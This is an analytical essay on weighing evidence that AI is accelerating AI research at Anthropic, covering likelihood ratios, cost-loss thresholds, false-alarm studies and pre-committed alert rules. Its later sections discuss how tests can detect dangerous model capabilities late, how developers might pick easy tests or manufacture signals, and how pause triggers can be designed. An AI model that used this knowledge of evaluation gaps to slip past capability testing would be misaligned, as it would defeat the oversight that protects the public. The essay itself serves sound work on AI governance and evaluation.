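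Public data are a better check on AECI, but they have offered only modest support. When models from all developers are included, METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The record on Epoch AI's public index rose steadily from December 2024 to April 2026, at about 14 points a year, with no new break after October 2025, though it leaves out the unreleased models.

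Revenue comes from customers, so a faulty benchmark can't affect it directly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

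Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and multiplies its revenue by ten every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Any indicator that combines data from several developers can show a false acceleration in this way.

METR's newest evidence, a study that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, doesn't solve the problem either, because it covers public models and not the unreleased ones that raised the estimate to 1.9.

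### Start dates and unreleased models

Any claim that progress has doubled depends on the period it is compared with. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The comparison period also includes the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Epoch AI compared curves fitted to four measures. Three accelerated, and the best fit for those was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by growth two to three times as fast as among models without reasoning. The fourth, built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Averaging slow and fast phases gives a lower rate than the fast phase alone, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate.

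METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. This range is wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the choice of method matters at least as much as noise in the scores.

Catching up with competitors could also produce a speed-up. Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration in public data. Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year, and a company that has stayed ten points behind catches up within a year. It gains 25 points that year, about 1.7 times its earlier rate, even though the frontier is moving no faster. Copying known methods is also easier than finding new ones, so the speed-up would probably end once the company took the lead.

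The unreleased models help answer this question, because a company that was only catching up should slow down after reaching the frontier. METR's data included three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. These models are also why Zvi rejects the idea of a one-off jump at Mythos.

But adding unreleased models can also distort a trend if they are dated differently from the others. Companies often finish a model months before they release it. If an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, a three-month difference would make 15 months of progress appear to take 12, a false speed-up of 1.25. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, so most of the reported acceleration does not depend on them.

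### A cautious and a bold calculation

The news about Anthropic contains three claims, and each needs its own likelihood ratio. The first is that the company's benchmark progress sped up by half or more in the year to October 2026. The second is that AI caused most of that speed-up. The third is that the speed-up will compound, which can be tested by checking whether the rate of progress rises by at least another half by October 2027.

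The count of past records gives a rough prior for the first claim. One break in 12 quarters is about 8% per quarter, or 28% per year. (This leaves out the possible break in spring 2026, which is part of the event in question.) Taken literally, METR's interval would imply a likelihood ratio in the thousands in favour of a speed-up. But the interval doesn't account for a poorly chosen comparison period, saturated benchmarks or a company catching up, and the chance of such artefacts limits how high the ratio can be.

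A cautious reader might give a real speed-up an 80% chance of producing a result like METR's, and these other explanations together a 20% chance of producing one without a speed-up. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4. A bolder reader who trusts METR to have found most such errors might lower the 20% to 4%, which raises the ratio to 20.

The evidence for the second claim is weaker because it depends on the redacted data. METR's judgement deserves some weight, as do employees' reports, though employees would probably credit AI whatever the true cause. Likelihood ratios between 1.5 and 5 seem defensible. A prior of 50% is a guess, since AI is an obvious possible cause, but so are money and staff.

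The main evidence for the third claim is that METR saw no significant bottleneck, but METR has little confidence in that finding. Cotra's extrapolation assumes that the speed-up compounds, so it should not count as further evidence for compounding. After the 2024 break, the only earlier case, growth settled at a higher rate and did not keep accelerating. AI was doing much less of the research then, so a prior of 20% may be too low, but a ratio much above 3 would be hard to defend.

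All the numbers below are illustrations. The second claim assumes the first, and the third assumes both.

| Claim | Prior | Cautious ratio | Cautious credence | Bold ratio | Bold credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress sped up | 28% | 4 | 61% | 20 | 89% |
| AI caused most of it | 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 5 | 83% |
| It will compound | 20% | 1.2 | 23% | 3 | 43% |
| All three | 3% | | 8% | | 32% |

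Both readers think benchmark progress probably sped up, and both doubt that all three claims are true. The bold reader's 32% is still about eleven times the prior for what would be an extraordinary outcome. They disagree most about how much to trust evidence that only Anthropic and METR have seen. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. More detail in that analysis could bring the two readers closer, but a new headline figure from the same index would add little.

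The public index offers a better test of the first claim. If Anthropic releases models as strong as the ones METR saw, the record should start to rise faster than 14 points a year. If it keeps rising at the old pace after those releases, and that result is four times as likely without a real speed-up as with one, the cautious reader should return to 28% on the first claim and the bold reader should fall to about 66%. Testing the second claim would require evidence from inside the company, such as a trial in which some research teams work without the newest models for a few weeks. Anthropic could run that trial and publish the result without revealing how its algorithms work.

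## How much credence is enough to act on

The cautious reader gives all three claims about Anthropic 8%, and the bold reader gives them 32%. Whether either should prepare for a compounding acceleration also depends on how much effort preparation takes and on how much harm it could prevent. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, because the premium is small compared with the price of a house.

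### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if the danger is real. Someone with credence p in the danger either pays C for certain or, without the precaution, loses pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > C / L

A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss is justified when credence in the warning is above 5%, and one that costs half the loss when it is above 50%. The loss includes only the harm that the precaution would prevent, so if the first precaution prevented only half of that harm, its threshold would be 10%.

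Both readers should take the precaution with a 5% threshold, and neither should take the one with a 50% threshold. Their disagreement matters only for precautions with thresholds between 8% and 32%.

A signal matters to a decision only if it moves credence across the threshold for taking a precaution. A report that raises credence from 5% to 28% justifies precautions with thresholds between those figures. Those with lower thresholds were already worth taking, and those with higher thresholds still aren't. If the source has an artefact rate of 0.1, its report can raise a 5% prior to at most 34%. Such a report can't on its own justify a precaution that costs more than about a third of the loss, however extreme the result.

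The rule is hardest to apply when nobody can estimate L. If the loss is a global catastrophe, C/L can look so small that almost any credence justifies almost any precaution, in which case the precaution was already justified before the signal. Drastic precautions also have dangers, such as handing the lead to a less careful competitor, and C should include them.

In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to five volcanoes. They ran machine-learning forecasts on past seismic data and compared the cost of acting on every alarm with the cost of never acting. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions causes a loss of $20 million. A missed eruption then costs $4 million on average, so one correct alarm pays for eight false ones. Acting on the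 forecasts would have cut total costs by 36%.

At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecasts gave 40 false alarms for one eruption, so about 98% of the alarms were false. Acting on them would still have reduced losses by about 90%, because closing the summit trails is cheap. These estimates were made with hindsight, assume that every alarm leads to a complete evacuation, and are tested on only one eruption.

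A good rule can also look wasteful for years. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, acting on the forecasts had cost more than doing nothing by the end of the record, because the volcano had been quiet for a long time. If someone takes precautions against 20 independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of being real, there is a 36% chance that none of them is.

The threshold also depends on how people value the loss. According to Ardid and colleagues, New Zealand officially values preventing one death at $2.7 million and the United States at $12.5 million. When deaths make up most of the loss, an American agency should act at little more than a fifth of the credence a New Zealand agency requires, even if they agree about the danger.

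### The value of waiting

Often there is a third option, which is to run a confirming test before deciding. Suppose that the loss is 100, the precaution costs 5, and a test that is always right costs 0.5. If the danger is real, the harm arrives before the test result with probability h. The average cost of testing first is then

0.5 + p[100h + 5(1 − h)]

Acting at once costs 5, and ignoring the signal costs 100p. The cheapest choice depends on both p and h:

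| Chance that harm comes before the result | Ignore the signal | Test first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 76% | Above 76% |
| 10% | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 31% | Above 31% |
| 50% | Below 1.1% | 1.1% to 8.6% | Above 8.6% |
| 90% | Below 5% | Never | Above 5% |

If credence is 28% and the chance of early harm is 10%, the average loss from testing first is about 4.6. That is slightly less than the loss from acting at once and far less than the loss of 28 from ignoring the signal.

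This calculation assumes that the precaution causes a loss of 5 even if the test later shows it to be unnecessary. A temporary step can cause a much smaller loss. Suppose that restricting access to a model during the test causes a loss of 0.1 and prevents any harm in that time. With the same 10% chance of early harm, the restriction is worth adding once credence passes about 1%. Taking the full precaution at once is then worthwhile only if credence is above 88%, because the restriction already prevents harm during the test.

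A developer can resume a delayed launch with little loss, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) once people have downloaded them. Releasing the weights therefore requires more confidence in the model's safety than a limited trial does.

A confirming test is worth running only if its result could change the decision, so a rerun that shares the original test's faults is of little use.

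### What false alarms cost

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to discount warnings after false alarms. Much of the evidence for it comes from tornado warnings, most of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. That is a large effect, but casualty records don't show how people responded to the warnings.

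*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. Each extra percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio lowered the odds that someone took protective action by about 2%. Yet people in counties with more false alarms did not report noticing more of them. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. If false alarms make people respond less, the reason may not be that people track how often they happen.

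A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county, which averaged almost 90%, did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Asked to imagine a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, and 44% said they would be more critical of them. But about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and the survey included few people with reliable warnings for comparison.

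Experiments can vary the false alarm ratio directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of nights. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile on average when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. A computer advised salting when that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, which gave false alarm ratios from 68% at the lowest threshold to 53% at the highest.

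Very high and very low ratios both led to worse decisions. Lowering the ratio slightly had no significant effect on decisions or on how often people followed the advice. Telling people the probability of a freeze improved both. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2016) reports similar results from another game. Recommendations given without probabilities were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities were, and combining the two captured most of the benefit of each.

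*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found little evidence that explaining how probabilities lead to a recommendation could replace giving the probabilities. In another road-salting experiment, with 164 students, explaining the arithmetic behind the advice or its long-run benefit did not improve their trust or their decisions.

Those explanations came before the outcome, and none of these studies tested the effect of explaining a withdrawal. Some indirect evidence suggests it would help. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents defined a false alarm as a warning without good cause, and some of them described it as a lie. The National Weather Service has no regular way to tell the public that a warning was false, or why, so people have to guess. In research on warning systems for drivers, people tolerated a false alarm better when they could recognise its cause. Still, an explanation may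 not fully restore trust. In one of the road-salting experiments, participants who had started with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

Forecasters can include lost credibility in the cost-loss rule by adding it to C. If a precaution costs 5, the loss is 100, and the expected damage to later warnings adds 3, the probability threshold for acting rises from 5% to 8%. The mixed evidence makes that 3 hard to estimate, but it doesn't make credibility a reason never to act on a weak signal.

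### When developers cannot rule out a danger

AI developers' rules usually require stronger safeguards once a model has a specified dangerous ability, but tests often can't show whether a model has that ability. One response is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as dangerous until there is enough evidence that it isn't.

Anthropic acted without being certain on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. These safeguards are meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical knowledge to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had this ability, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of requests related to such weapons, so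 most customers would hardly notice them. Withholding the model would have cost Anthropic far more, so by the cost-loss rule it would have required a higher credence.

OpenAI similarly announced on 7 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September, so waiting for that finding would have delayed the stricter controls by 25 days.

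Readers can easily mistake "cannot rule out" for "probably". If a developer classifies every model that it thinks has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, outsiders can learn from the announcement only that the developer's credence is above 5%. Most models near that threshold should turn out to be harmless, and the policy could still be right. Astra's later classification is one success, and one case is too few to show how often provisional warnings turn out to be correct.

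The meaning of "cannot rule out" also depends on the quality of the tests. A developer with weak tests can rule out very little and may flag harmless models, while one eager to release may choose tests that are too easy to pass. To interpret the phrase, or a claim that a danger has been ruled out, readers need to know how often the tests would miss a dangerous model.

### Safety margins and testing lags

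Some precautions take months to prepare, so an alert that sounds only at the danger threshold comes too late for them. Earthquake early-warning systems, as Ardid and colleagues describe, set their alert threshold for predicted shaking below the level that causes damage. They miss fewer damaging earthquakes as a result, but send more false alerts.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, proposes a similar margin for AI that speeds up AI research. It sets the danger threshold at software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, and the alert level at twice as fast. (Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration is also a doubling, but of overall progress.) A company reaches the alert level if it makes three years' progress in 18 months and AI is a plausible cause. Forethought recommends pausing development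 at that point unless strong protections are already in place.

Measuring progress over 18 months makes a lucky result less likely to trigger the alert, but it can also make the alert come too late. Suppose progress starts at its normal pace, which then doubles every year. When the average pace over the previous 18 months reaches twice normal and triggers the alert, the current pace is already 3.2 times normal, which is past the danger threshold. A six-month average would trigger the alert at about 2.4 times normal. Forethought allows this shorter period when AI is very likely to be the cause of the speedup. It also proposes a separate alert based on how many AI research tasks a model can do alone, in case progress speeds up too suddenly for the first alert to help.

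Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how late testers are likely to discover a dangerous ability. They place danger on a single scale and assume that each test detects one level of it. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that a model has reached level y without any test showing that it passed an earlier level y* is

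exp(−k(y − y*))

As models go further past the threshold, more tests have a chance to reveal it. In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and models advance by one unit per period. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce its two cases. Good testing discovers the crossing half a period late on average, and poor testing discovers it about one and a half periods late, if at all. The last row adds an alert level at 3:

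| | Good testing (k = 2) | Poor testing (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing still undetected at level 10 | Under 0.01% | 8% |
| The same, if detection falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| Alert at level 3 sounds before level 5 | 98% | 63% |

The middle row shows what happens if testers, like METR with Mythos, lack hard enough tests for the most capable models. A lower alert level helps because models reach it while the tests still work. For a 95% chance of an alert before models reach the danger threshold, the margin between the alert level and that threshold must be about 3/k, which is 1.5 units with good testing and 6 with poor testing.

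The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never give false positives, so lowering the alert level appears to have no downside. Bova and colleagues also warn that prompt detection may not lead to action. Staff with a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then run new tests to justify the dismissal.

### Acting too early and acting too late

The people who pay for a precaution are often not the people it protects. Closing Whakaari costs tour operators money, while an eruption endangers visitors and guides. Ardid and colleagues note that operators may lobby against closures. An AI company has a similar reason to resist a pause, since it would bear much of the cost, while most of the people a dangerous model could harm are outside the company.

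A rule that reacts strongly to one signal also gives power to anyone who can produce one. A company might publicise an alarming result to impress investors, or to encourage regulations that burden smaller rivals. It might also avoid a test that could force it to pause. Suppose interested parties create a false report in 30% of the periods when there is nothing to report. This is equivalent to an artefact rate of 0.3, at which a report in the earlier example raised a 5% prior to only 13%. Past records may understate this problem, because people have more reason to create a false signal once they know that others will act on it.

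Waiting for certainty can be worse than acting on a false alarm. In 1985, scientists warned that an eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia could send mudflows into the town of Armero. The mudflows came and killed more than 20,000 people. The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. In 1976, French authorities evacuated about 70,000 people around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, and the major eruption they feared never came. Ardid and colleagues report that later assessments considered that evacuation justified.

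Certainty about AI may also come too late to be useful. The physics results described earlier took five to ten months to overturn. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow by a factor of 2.4 to 5.7 in that time.

An unconfirmed signal can justify a temporary restriction and an urgent test even if it can't justify a long pause, because the arguments against acting on one signal apply mainly to burdensome, lasting measures and the arguments against waiting apply mainly to doing nothing. Keeping the first response small also limits what anyone can gain from a false signal.

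### What a rule should fix in advance

If a company or regulator waits for a signal before deciding how to respond, people with a stake in the answer will press for the response that suits them. It can avoid some of this by publishing a rule beforehand. Here is an illustrative rule for a sudden acceleration at one developer:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A named index rises at twice its usual rate over six months |
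| First response | Only staff who need the newest model can use it |
| Confirming test | Another organisation tests the model on private tasks |
| Deadline | 30 days, and the restriction stays if the developer causes a delay |
| If the test confirms the signal | The developer pauses training until it has stronger safeguards |
| Standing down | The test finds ordinary progress, and the index stays below the trigger for two months |

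The trigger should specify which version of the index to use and how to calculate its usual rate, since either choice can create or remove an apparent acceleration. The rule should also define what result would count as confirmation. Otherwise, people who dislike the result can change the standard afterwards.

The restriction should stay in place if the test isn't finished within 30 days. If it expired automatically, a developer that wants to release its model could benefit from withholding access or data. Keeping it in place gives the developer a reason to help the testers finish. But testers can also cause delays, so an independent reviewer should be able to lift the restriction when the testers are at fault.

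An alert should usually stay on until more than one reading has fallen below the trigger, or it may switch on and off with every fluctuation. At Whakaari, Ardid and colleagues tested a rule that kept an alert active until the forecast had stayed below its threshold for five days. Alerts would have covered only 118 of 1,645 days, including the period before the fatal eruption of December 2019. Forethought suggests that if a company resumes development after investigating a warning, it should review the decision monthly for six months and choose a new test that would make it pause again.

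The absence of harm alone does not justify lifting a precaution that could have prevented it. When a company restricts a model and no attack follows, the model may have been harmless or the restriction may have worked. The confirming test has to measure what the model can do, preferably in a secure setting without the safeguards.

When an alarm ends, whoever raised it should publish the reason, say whether the original reading was wrong, and give their credence before, during and after the alarm. In the earlier example of a withdrawn signal, those figures would be 5%, 28% and 3%. Readers could then see that the forecaster never called the change likely and that the precaution was a response to a 28% chance.
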